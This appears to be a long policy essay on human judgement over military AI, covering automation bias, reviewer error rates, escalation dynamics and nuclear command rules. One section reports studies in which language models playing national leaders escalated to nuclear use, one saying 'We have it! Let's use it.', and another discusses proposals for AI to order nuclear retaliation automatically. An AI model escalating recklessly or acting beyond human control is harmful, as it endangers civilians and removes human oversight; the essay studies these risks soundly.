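*Black Box Warfare*, an Israeli study, came closer to real targeting. Its abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of an AI system for choosing targets. They showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike might kill many civilians.

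This is the opposite of the 20-second approvals that Abraham's sources described for Lavender. There were only six sources, all officers, but they were describing approvals made during a war. The study's participants knew that researchers were watching, as one reader of the blog objected, and they had not spent weeks seeing the system's suggestions approved.

Kahn and colleagues write that the original reports were probably wrong to claim that officers had only seconds to decide, and that Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. They rely on a Washington Post article for this and give no review times. A commander's choice of threshold would not show that the human check worked, because officers could still have approved whatever scored above it.

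The Israeli result is also weaker evidence about whether people catch errors than it appears. According to another reader's summary, the experiments compared AI advice with advice from human analysts. People who prefer the analyst may reject the AI's good advice along with its bad advice.

### The Patriot and the Vincennes

Accidents involve real pressure, which surveys lack, but each is only one case. In March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18, killing the pilot.

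The computer's loose criteria were only part of the problem in the Tornado case. The British inquiry found that the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training covered general threats and did not concentrate on recognising false alarms. The aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed. The crew also lacked full information about the airspace because some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that crews learned to trust its software.

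The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide and almost nothing to compare with the computer's label, so the case is a less plain example of automation bias than people often suggest. A more suspicious crew might still have fired, because waiting would have seemed likely to get them killed. The case shows that a person's approval adds little protection if the person has no independent information and has learned to treat the machine as right. A single case can't establish how often crews would make the same mistake.

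In July 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues present this as the equivalent case for algorithm aversion, because the crew rejected a correct identification by the ship's Aegis system. The Pentagon's investigation supports a slightly different account. Aegis recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship and transmitting a code used by Iranian fighters. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the crew expected an attack from the air.

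So the crew misread data that were largely right, and do not seem to have knowingly overruled the system. The display made the mistake easier. It showed the altitude as a number without indicating whether it was rising or falling, so an operator had to remember one reading and compare it with the next. Arkin would call this misreading scenario fulfilment. The case shows that accurate software does not prevent a disaster if frightened people misunderstand it. It does not show that the crew should have let the system fire by itself, since Aegis supplied the data and people had to judge what they meant.

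### What a careless reviewer costs

The combined error rate of a machine and its reviewer depends on how many of the machine's errors the reviewer catches. If a system is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the reviewer catches 80 per cent of its errors, 2 per cent of all recommendations are wrong but approved. If a deferential reviewer catches only 30 per cent of the same system's errors, that figure rises to 7 per cent.

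Reviewers also reject correct recommendations. In an invented example, 90 of the system's 100 recommendations are correct. The careful reviewer rejects 9 of the correct ones and the deferential reviewer rejects 1. A reviewer with an extreme aversion to algorithms rejects half of all recommendations, whatever the evidence.

| Reviewer | Wrong targets approved | Correct targets rejected | Total approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
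|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 100 | 10% |
| Careful | 2 | 9 | 83 | 2.4% |
| Deferential | 7 | 1 | 96 | 7.3% |
| Refuses half at random | 5 | 45 | 50 | 10% |

The careful reviewer prevents five more wrong attacks than the deferential one but also rejects eight more correct targets. That is worth it if a wrong attack does more than 1.6 times as much harm as a correct one does good. It will usually be worth it when the target is a building, because staff can check a rejected target again and strike it the next day. In missile defence, rejecting eight real missiles could be far worse than firing at five false targets if all five are debris, but not if one is an airliner.

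Refusing half of the proposed attacks at random halves the number of wrong attacks only because it halves the number of all attacks. Each remaining attack is as likely to be wrong as it would be without a human check, so the armed force could get the same result by switching the software off half the time.

If a system is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the rough catch rates from the aircraft experiment imply that the cadets would approve a wrong recommendation in about 3 per cent of all cases, and members of the public in about 7 per cent. Real catch rates could be much lower, particularly if the reviewer sees only the data that led the system to its error.

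Improving the software can make the combined result worse. Suppose engineers reduce its error rate from 10 per cent to 4, but officers come to trust it so much that they catch only 30 per cent of its errors instead of 80. The share of recommendations that are wrong and approved would rise from 2 per cent to 2.8. The better software would bring that share below 2 per cent only if officers caught more than half of the remaining errors, which are rarer and probably harder to see.

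### Explanations and confidence scores

To help reviewers, designers often have the software explain its recommendation. In the Israeli study, explanations reduced algorithm aversion and led participants to evaluate the advice more thoughtfully. This would improve the human check if participants accepted more of the correct advice without also accepting more of the wrong advice.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. The designs that worked best made people think critically about the output and verify it independently.

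An explanation can improve decisions overall and still cause more wrong attacks. Suppose officers approve 70 per cent of correct targets and 30 per cent of wrong ones without explanations, and 90 per cent of correct targets and 50 per cent of wrong ones with them. Of 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong, the officers would judge 86 correctly with explanations instead of 70, which a researcher could fairly report as a large improvement. But they would also approve five wrong targets instead of three, and the share of approved targets that are wrong would rise from 4.5 per cent to 5.8.

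The value of the human check depends largely on whether the software's explanation gives the officer something to check. If the software says that it labelled a house a command post because enemy officers' cars stood outside on 12 of the last 14 days, that may be true but omit the family who moved in yesterday. The date when someone last confirmed what the building was would be more useful to the officer. In Minab, such a date might have shown that the classification was old, which a fluent account of the site's military value would have hidden.

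Confidence scores raise a similar problem. In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the source of the advice was labelled as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was labelled as still being tested. (The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as its text does, so the ratio between these figures is more reliable than the figures themselves.) The label made almost no difference to the public's responses. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust, and a tool that has passed more tests does generally deserve more trust. But in this experiment the researchers had randomised the accuracy of the advice, so a "tested" source was no more likely to be right, and the cadets had no way to check the label.

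A classifier's score can mislead in the same way. An officer who has learned to trust high scores will be least careful when the classifier gives a wrong target a high score, such as 0.97.

### Approval without control

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, heard evidence on military AI. The commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists decision support systems and "the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions" among its concerns. The witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a governance institute and a university ethics centre, and Military Times reported their warning that human approval may not be enough.

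The evidence supports a limited version of that warning. In the aircraft experiment, people with a clear picture and some skill at the task rejected most wrong advice, so human approval can be a real check. The loss of the Tornado shows that approval can add little when the people giving it have neither independent information nor time. The person Anna Mysyshyn described at the hearing, who supervises several systems at once, is in a situation closer to the Patriot crew's than to the cadets'.

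The natural reply is that people who choose targets without AI check them no better. Analysts misread what they saw before the Kabul strike of 2021, and the crew of the Vincennes misread their own instruments. Even Hehir, who opposes the rush to use AI in war, acknowledges that the destruction of the school in Minab "has been blamed primarily on human error". A commander who defers to software might also have deferred just as readily to a colleague. In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers in 6.5 per cent of trials after advice from an AI and in 6.1 per cent after advice from a human analyst, a difference that chance could easily explain.

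Some supporters would go further and leave the task to the machine. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, compared machines with human operators in July 2026 and said, "Let the AI do it" (Stassis, 2026). If a machine is much better at a task than the person checking it, the check can make the result worse. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people and AI working together did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. The finding also implies that a poor tool can make a good analyst's results worse.

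Neither side can yet say which description fits a real targeting staff. To find out, researchers would have to give comparable targets to staff working alone, to software alone and to staff using the software, and count the wrong targets approved and the correct ones rejected. Records of past strikes may not help. Hehir writes that when asked about reported AI-assisted strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon replied that it could not determine whether AI had played a part.

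Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) found little sign that the Pentagon monitors how AI tools affect their users' judgement. A former senior military official who had worked on deploying AI in combat told the outlet that "maybe that hasn't been put in place" because of the urgency of getting the models into use.

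## Escalation and nuclear release

A country that drops its checks can push a more careful rival into dropping its own. Suppose officers in country A take ten minutes to confirm that a missile is coming, and country B adopts software that lets it strike several minutes sooner. A's officers may no longer have ten minutes, so A cuts the check to two. A will now fire sooner and on weaker evidence, which gives B's planners a reason to shorten their check again. Each step makes sense to the country that takes it, but both become more likely to start a war by mistake.

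Leaders also have less chance to stop a mistake from spreading. If A's software wrongly classifies an exercise as preparations to attack, A may put its missiles on alert, and B's software may then classify that alert as preparations to attack. Suppose the two leaders need 20 minutes to reach each other by phone. If each response takes an hour, they can speak before the first one is complete, but if each takes two minutes, the two sides will have completed ten responses by the time the leaders speak.

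### Two games with different remedies

Whether restraint is possible depends on what each country gains by hurrying alone. The table gives invented payoffs for two cases, and higher numbers are better.

| What the countries do | Hurrying alone pays well | Hurrying alone pays little |
|---|---|---|
| Both check carefully | A 6, B 6 | A 6, B 6 |
| Only A hurries | A 8, B 2 | A 5, B 3 |
| Only B hurries | A 2, B 8 | A 3, B 5 |
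| Both hurry | A 4, B 4 | A 4, B 4 |

If hurrying while the other side checks brings a large enough advantage, A does better by hurrying whatever B does. It gets 8 instead of 6 if B checks, and 4 instead of 2 if B hurries. B is in the same position, so both hurry and get 4, although both would get 6 if they checked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to check carefully isn't enough, because each side gains by breaking it. Restraint requires inspections or penalties that make cheating unattractive.

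If A and B deal with each other repeatedly, B can penalise A for hurrying. Suppose B discovers after a year that A has been hurrying, and then hurries permanently in response. A gains 2 units in the first year and loses 2 in every later year, so A does at least as well by showing restraint if it values next year at least half as much as this one. If discovery takes three years, A must value each year at least 79 per cent as much as the one before. Discovery would probably be slow, because satellite images can be used to count missile silos but not to measure how long an officer has to check a warning.

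If hurrying while the other side checks brings little advantage, perhaps because B's missile submarines would survive a surprise attack, the countries face a coordination problem in which A prefers to do whatever B does. If p is the probability A assigns to B checking, the expected value to A is 3 + 3p for checking and 4 + p for hurrying, so A should check whenever it thinks B is more likely than not to check. Talks, hotlines and even non-binding statements can help here, since neither side wants to cheat once it trusts the other. If A's forces were so safe that checking while B hurried was worth more than 4 to A, it should check even without an agreement.

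Nobody has measured the real payoffs, which probably differ between drone combat and a nuclear standoff. Governments act on the payoffs they believe they face, so two governments convinced that speed wins will both hurry, even if their real payoffs are those in the second column.

### When better information calms a crisis

Defenders of AI in warning systems reply that it can slow a crisis by showing that no attack is under way. On 9 November 1979, American warning computers displayed a large Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had got into the live system. Officers checked the data coming directly from satellites and radars, found no missiles and stood down within minutes. Faster analysis would shorten such checks.

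In an invented example, the chance of an attack on a tense night is 1 in 1,000. A satellite system reports an attack 99 per cent of the time if there is one and 1 per cent of the time if there isn't. After an alert, the chance that the attack is real is about 9 per cent. If a radar that misses 5 per cent of attacks then detects nothing, the chance falls to about 0.5 per cent. A government that can rule out an attack this quickly takes less risk by waiting.

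Faster software supports human judgement only if commanders spend the time it saves on checking. If software cuts confirmation from five minutes to one, a president could have four more minutes to think, or planners could arrange to fire four minutes sooner. Better sensors also help a country find its rival's hidden missiles. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that such advances make nuclear arsenals easier to destroy in a first strike, which would give a country more to gain from acting quickly when its rival does not.

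### Language models in the leader's chair

Researchers have also put language models in the place of the leaders. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which a single model ran eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each nation chose among 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models ten times in each of three scenarios (a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack), for a total of 150 runs. They told the models that the models' actions would have real-world consequences.

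GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 did so in about 0.2 per cent of its actions in the neutral scenario, an average of 1.2 nuclear actions per run. GPT-4-Base, a version without safety training, did so in about 7 per cent of its actions, or some 20 per run, and once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it." None of the five models showed statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 days. All five are now long out of date, so the rates do not describe current models.

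In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two players led fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, each leader assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more severe one and told only the side that had made the choice.

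| Result | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Games won without a deadline | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Games won with a deadline | 33% | 38% | 75% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Only Gemini chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident escalated the lesser nuclear action it had chosen. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and strikes.

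GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Without one, it usually stayed below nuclear use and lost every game to the other two models. With one, the median of its highest escalation level rose from 175 to 900, on a scale where 450 marks the first use of nuclear weapons and 1,000 marks all-out war. This is not good evidence about shorter decision times, because the deadline was a last turn in the story and did not give the model less time to think. The games with deadlines also had different plots. The result does show that a model that looks restrained in one test may not be restrained in another.

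The rules of the game account for some of the aggression. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn, so a side could win with a nuclear strike that its opponent failed to match. Real leaders would expect the opponent to retaliate with its surviving missiles. No people played the same game for comparison. Rivera and colleagues noted that people in similar war games tend to be more cautious than the models they tested, and Payne cites an experiment by Max Lamparth and others in which models were more aggressive than national security experts.

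A simulation without real stakes can show that a model is capable of recommending a nuclear strike, and which wording leads it to do so. It can also compare models under the same rules, but it can't show how likely a model is to give such advice in a real crisis. Even within Payne's game, Claude's record of no all-out wars in 14 appearances is compatible with a true rate of nearly one in five.

Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, but expects the models to contribute to target selection, escalation assessment and crisis communication. A leader with no time to question an assessment that the enemy's resolve is cracking may still be acting on a model's judgement. In one game, Claude made that assessment of GPT-5.2, which then threatened an all-out nuclear strike and won.

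### An automated response

Nuclear release is the hardest case for human judgement because leaders have minutes to decide and nobody can correct a mistake afterwards. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) put the warning time at about 30 minutes for a missile launched from land and 15 minutes for one launched from a submarine. A hypersonic cruise missile may leave only six minutes. Only the president can order American nuclear use, and would have less than ten minutes to take in the warning, review the options and choose.

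Lowther and McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, argued that even a few minutes of human deliberation may be too long if an attack could destroy the chain of command before an order goes out. They suggested that the president choose responses in advance, and that an AI system detect an attack, pick the matching response and order it.

Lowther and McGiffin also considered three other remedies: forces that can absorb a first strike, a policy of striking first on warning of an attack, and missiles placed close enough to rivals to leave them equally little time to respond. The last would start the spiral on purpose, hoping to frighten rivals into negotiating. They conceded that a race would follow if one power refused to negotiate, and that AI's failures are "numerous".

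Five years later, the pair returned to the idea in War on the Rocks. *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* gives the system two modes. In manual mode, it would speed up the analysis of warning data and show the president the response that best fits a choice made in peacetime. In automatic mode, it would order that response itself. The president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the adversary. Several algorithms of different design would perform each task, and a person would step in if the algorithms disagreed.

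Lowther and McGiffin maintain that this avoids giving AI decision-making authority. That is true of the manual mode but not of the automatic mode, where the software decides whether an attack is happening after the president has already chosen the response.

The best argument for the automatic mode is that an enemy could not escape retaliation by killing the president. Payne cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz which suggest that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. But a credible threat deters only deliberate attacks, and a false alarm can set off the system even if the enemy has done nothing. Deliberate attacks and accidental launches both end in nuclear war, so the automatic mode makes a country safer only if it prevents more deliberate attacks than it causes accidental launches, and nobody has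 the data to estimate either number.

*Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019), published within a month of the original proposal, replied that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue". One reason for doubt is that agreement between algorithms may mean little. Suppose three algorithms each mistake a harmless event for an attack once in 10,000 cases. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will be wrong together once in a trillion cases. If one mistake in a hundred comes from a weakness they share, all three will be wrong together about once in a million cases. They would share at least one weakness, because no sensor data exists from a real nuclear attack on the United States.

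Perimeter, the Soviet system that inspired the proposal, also works differently. Once someone activates it, it launches if it loses contact with the leadership. Lowther and McGiffin themselves say this may have let Soviet leaders wait out a first strike, confident that retaliation would follow even if they died. The proposed American system, in automatic mode, would respond to incoming weapons before any had landed.

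A country can also make it safer to wait before retaliating by using submarines and mobile missiles, the first of the pair's alternatives. They object that this means accepting many American deaths. But retaliating sooner would save few of those people, except where it destroyed missiles the enemy had not yet fired. An automatic system might also lead a rival to build one, and with two such systems, a single false alarm could start a war that neither leader chose.

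### What Petrov added

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre near Moscow when a new satellite system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. David Hoffman recounts in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He was right, as the system had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

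Petrov thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also knew that the system was new and had faults, and the ground radars had not confirmed an attack. He later said he had been far from certain. Still, his judgement affected the outcome of the check, because he rejected the computer's report of an attack, partly for reasons unrelated to the satellites.

Designers could have written much of this reasoning into a program. A rule to wait for radar would have stopped the same alarm, and American practice already requires both satellites and radars to confirm a launch. But waiting uses up the minutes that an automatic response is supposed to save. A rule to disregard small attacks would also have worked that night, but an enemy who learned of it could send five missiles at the capital. Petrov had an advantage over any such rule because he could doubt the system without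 knowing what had gone wrong with it.

The case does not prove that Petrov alone prevented a war. He could not launch anything, and his superiors might have caught the error if he had reported the alarm as real. Another officer with the same screen might have reported it as real. A person can catch a fault that the designers never imagined, but this may depend on who is on duty.

### The rules on nuclear use

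The broadest American commitment is in the Pentagon's *Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), which promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The Biden administration wrote the review, and a later administration can replace it.

Congress followed with section 1638 of the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year. The section states a policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear weapons (AGORA, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*), but it sets no penalty or procedure for checking compliance. It appears to remain in force, as *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, the Federation of American Scientists' overview of notable nuclear provisions in the following year's act, mentions no change to it.

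In November 2024, Joe Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Digital Watch's *Biden and Xi reach agreement to restrict AI in nuclear weapons decisions* cited a Reuters report that it was unclear whether talks or action would follow. The statement is not binding and provides for no inspections. It could still help if the two countries face a coordination problem, but would do little in a prisoner's dilemma.

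The US Congress considered a stricter rule in 2026. Arms Control Today reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Senate Democrats blocked the bill in July in protest at the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight of the Department*. After the November elections, lawmakers still hoped to pass a version negotiated with the House, as Defense Daily's *Industry Groups ‘Urge’ Congress To Block Stock Buyback Restriction* reported. Democrats will have majorities in both chambers of the next Congress. Any bill that has not passed lapses when that Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, the date given in Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

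These texts mostly concern the decision to launch. A president's decision also depends on what information reaches the president, and software that filters warning data can determine that in advance, as a filter on drone video can. Such a filter could have removed the flash of sunlight that triggered Petrov's satellite alarm, but it could also discard the one radar reading that contradicts a false alarm.

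| Text | Status in late 2026 | Does it cover AI that filters warning data? |
|---|---|---|
| *Nuclear Posture Review* | Policy statement from 2022 | Arguably, through the word "informing" |
| Section 1638 | Law, but only a statement of policy | No, and it welcomes AI in early warning networks |
| Biden–Xi statement | Non-binding | Not expressly |
| Senate committee draft | Not law | Not expressly |
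| Gillibrand bill | Not law | Yes, as a high-consequence use |

Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop section 1638, confirms in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy allows AI in early warning while people keep the final authorisation. Even with the word "informing", the 2022 review leaves a gap, because an officer who reads only what an AI filter lets through still formally counts as a human in the loop.

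The bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June 2026 goes furthest, classing "any use relating to nuclear command, control, and communications" as a high-consequence application of AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). The Pentagon's handbook on nuclear matters, which Lowther and McGiffin quote, counts detection, warning and attack assessment among the functions of nuclear command, control and communications. The bill would therefore cover a filter used long before anyone decides to launch, although classifying a use as high-consequence does not in itself forbid it.

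## Keeping human judgement real, and who can require it

A president with less than ten minutes to answer a missile warning cannot check a computer's output the way an officer with a week to study a building can. Weapons releases also differ in whether the attack can wait, how many civilians are likely to be nearby, and whether testers can find out how often the system is wrong.

### Five kinds of release

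| Release | Time to decide | Can it wait, or be undone? | Civilians at risk | Can testers measure the errors? | Feasible human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | About a minute | No | Mostly people in aircraft | Yes, with test flights | Choose the settings beforehand; stop the system if something looks wrong |
| Counter-drone defence | Seconds to minutes | Jamming can sometimes be undone, shooting can't | Few at the front, many around bases at home | Yes, until the enemy changes its drones | Approve each shot where civilians fly; supervise elsewhere |
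| Strike on a moving launcher | Minutes to an hour or so | It can wait briefly | Depends on the road | Yes for the type of vehicle, less so for decoys | Look at the image and the surroundings before approving |
| Planned strike on a building | Hours to days | It can usually wait | Often many | Yes for its outline, hardly for its use | Check recent, independent evidence and weigh the expected harm |
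| Strike on a named person | Days for the evidence, sometimes minutes for the strike | It can usually wait | Often the person's family | Hardly at all | Build the case without the score, then check who else is there |

In missile defence, people can contribute most before the missile appears. Article 36 would object to confining their role to that stage, because it wants a person to take a positive action for each attack. The Red Cross would probably accept this arrangement within limits. Its 2021 position would confine autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, restrict where and how long they operate, keep them away from civilians, and require a supervisor who can step in. A battery guarding a desert base could meet those conditions more easily than one under an airline route.

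Commanders facing a swarm of drones would dispute any rule that a person must approve each shot. If 50 drones arrive within two minutes, one officer has 2.4 seconds to decide on each. The rule makes more sense near a civilian airport, because a wrong shot could bring down a passenger aircraft. Crews there could try jamming first, although jamming does not stop drones that navigate using onboard software.

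An officer watching a launcher through a drone's camera usually has a few minutes to look for a bus behind it. Supporters of autonomous weapons would reply that an enemy can jam the radio link, leaving a weapon that is waiting for approval useless. The officer can partly avoid this problem by selecting the launcher before the link fails and letting the weapon follow that one vehicle. If the link fails before anyone has seen the launcher, the force must either give up the attack or rely on a commander's advance approval for the area.

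For a planned strike on a building, the objection comes from planners who want to hit hundreds of targets before the enemy can react. Surprise is valuable, but they prepare most of those targets in advance and could check them then.

Strikes on named people cause the sharpest disagreement. The Israel Defense Forces says its analysts already examine each person independently. Some critics would forbid software from scoring people, and the difficulty of testing such software supports their position. Engineers can test whether software recognises a launcher by driving a real one past a camera, but they have no comparable test for identifying militants because nobody has a reliable list of who is and is not one. An army can only measure how often the software agrees with its own analysts, who may make the same mistakes.

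### Seven measures and what they cost

Researchers and officials have proposed several ways to make an approval more than a click. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Measure | Added time per target | Cost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on approvals per reviewer | None, with enough reviewers | More staff |
| Second source independent of the AI | A minute for a public map, hours for a new satellite image | Sensors and analysts |
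| Recorded reasons | One or two minutes | Someone has to read them |
| Planted errors | None for real targets | Time spent on false ones |
| Training on failures | None | Days per person, repeated when the software changes |
| Testing in the conditions of use | None | Weeks or months before fielding |
| Review after strikes | None | Perhaps a working day per strike |

American medicine has a precedent for limiting approvals. Laboratory staff who search cervical smears for signs of cancer may examine at most 100 slides a day, spread over at least eight hours, or just under five minutes each. Congress ordered limits after newspapers reported that overworked laboratories were missing cancers. Like reviewers of AI recommendations, these staff look through many normal cases for a few bad ones.

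A limit doesn't have to slow a campaign if the force hires enough reviewers. At ten minutes a target, checking the Iran war's average of about 340 strikes a day would take about 57 hours, which would require about seven reviewers working eight-hour shifts. A first day with 1,000 targets would require 21. Even at an hour per target, that day would require 125, far fewer than the 2,000 people who supported the targeting cell of 2003. But a limit only creates time for a check, and a reviewer can still spend most of that time on something else.

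In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Linda Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow wrong automated advice and to miss problems the automation did not report. Two officers reading the same screen may therefore be little better than one. A public map or a recent photograph gives them a second source to compare with the screen. In Minab, online maps labelled the school correctly while the targeting database did not.

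The evidence for having people record their reasons is encouraging, but it comes from laboratories. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer errors of both omission and commission when they had to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance (*Accountability and Automation Bias*, 2000). Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice, for instance by having them decide before they saw it (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021). Participants using these designs followed wrong advice less often than those who were only given explanations, though they disliked the designs that helped most.

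Before seeing the software's reasons, an officer could write one sentence on why the house is a command post. Staff under pressure may paste in the same sentence every time, or ask a language model to write it, so somebody has to read a sample of what they submit. The rule should apply to both approvals and refusals. If only refusals need a written reason, as in Hegseth's counter-drone memo, approving becomes the easier choice.

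Airport X-ray software already plants errors, occasionally adding the image of a weapon to a harmless bag and recording whether the screener notices. This helps because people overlook things they rarely see. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), volunteers missed 7 per cent of target objects when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when one image in 100 did. An officer checking software that is nearly always right is also looking for something rare.

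Planted errors would also measure the catch rate, which no armed force has published. If one recommendation in ten is a plant and a reviewer checks six an hour, the reviewer will see 50 plants in about two working weeks. If the reviewer catches 40 of them, the true catch rate is probably between 69 and 91 per cent. But the system has to cancel a planted target the moment somebody approves it, and a fault in that step could kill people. A force could avoid this risk by planting errors only in exercises, but reviewers would then know that they were being tested.

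Training has a more mixed record. In the study of crews, training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong advice but no better at noticing problems the automation had missed. Some staff seem to have overlooked problems of this kind before Minab. Letting trainees experience automation failures may work better than telling them about them. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Elin Bahner and colleagues had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an automated adviser. Those who had seen the adviser fail in training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though not always completely.

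*AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends both training and clear limits on what a system is used for. A commander who knows that a model passed its tests only in open country can forbid its use in a town or demand further tests first.

Testers need about 300 trials without an error to be 95 per cent confident that a system errs less than once in 100 targets. The January strategy sets a goal of having the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release. Testers would have to run about ten error-free trials a day to finish in time, and start again with each new model. Yet the administration has proposed cutting the budget of the Pentagon's operational testing office by two-thirds, according to Arms Control Today.

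Reviewing strikes afterwards is too late for the people in the first building that a system wrongly identifies as a target, but it may save lives by preventing similar errors. It can also find errors that every earlier source shared, provided that investigators use evidence from the ground and don't just reread the database. Because review doesn't delay the release, it suits missile defence as well as planned attacks.

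The Red Cross has called since 2019 for people to keep control and judgement over tasks with serious consequences for human life, even if this means working at human speed. Checking a map and writing down a reason would add a few minutes to a targeting process that takes days when the target is a building. The same steps would use up all the warning time for an incoming missile, so the crew have to do the equivalent work when they choose the system's settings.

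### What the auditors found

The best recent evidence of how the Pentagon applies its own safeguards is *Artificial Intelligence*, a report published on 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The report examines "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. This approach builds on the ethical principles of 2020 and six tenets from a 2021 memorandum. The tenets include oversight, verification and real-time monitoring.

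The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. GAO surveyed officials about ten of them, including tools that identify targets automatically, process surveillance or improve tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR report carried by an Arizona radio station, gives the main results:

- Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment.
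- Four said that the project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment.

The first result is not bad in itself, because a careful team looks for risks and finds some. Readers cannot tell from the count whether the other four projects were safer or their teams had looked less hard. The second result could mean that the projects contradicted the tenets or that nobody had written the tenets into them. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that in these four cases "no requirements" matched the tenets, which suggests the latter.

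The third result is the most worrying for anyone who relies on review to catch mistakes, because staff may not learn that a model's accuracy has slipped if nobody monitors it after deployment. The ten selected projects cannot be assumed to represent all 378, and some were at an early stage. Most of the officials had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo and are not a formal department instruction.

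The Responsible AI Division, the office responsible for promoting them, had filled only three of its ten authorised posts in February 2026, and officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI remained incomplete in April 2026. A council for sharing solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and four parts of the department said that working together could have eased problems they faced in the meantime.

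GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and act on staffing. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by 22 October, a GAO representative told NPR. Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that the staff shortage could make it harder to teach the force how AI works. He argued that troops need to recognise when it may be inappropriate to hand a decision to a machine.

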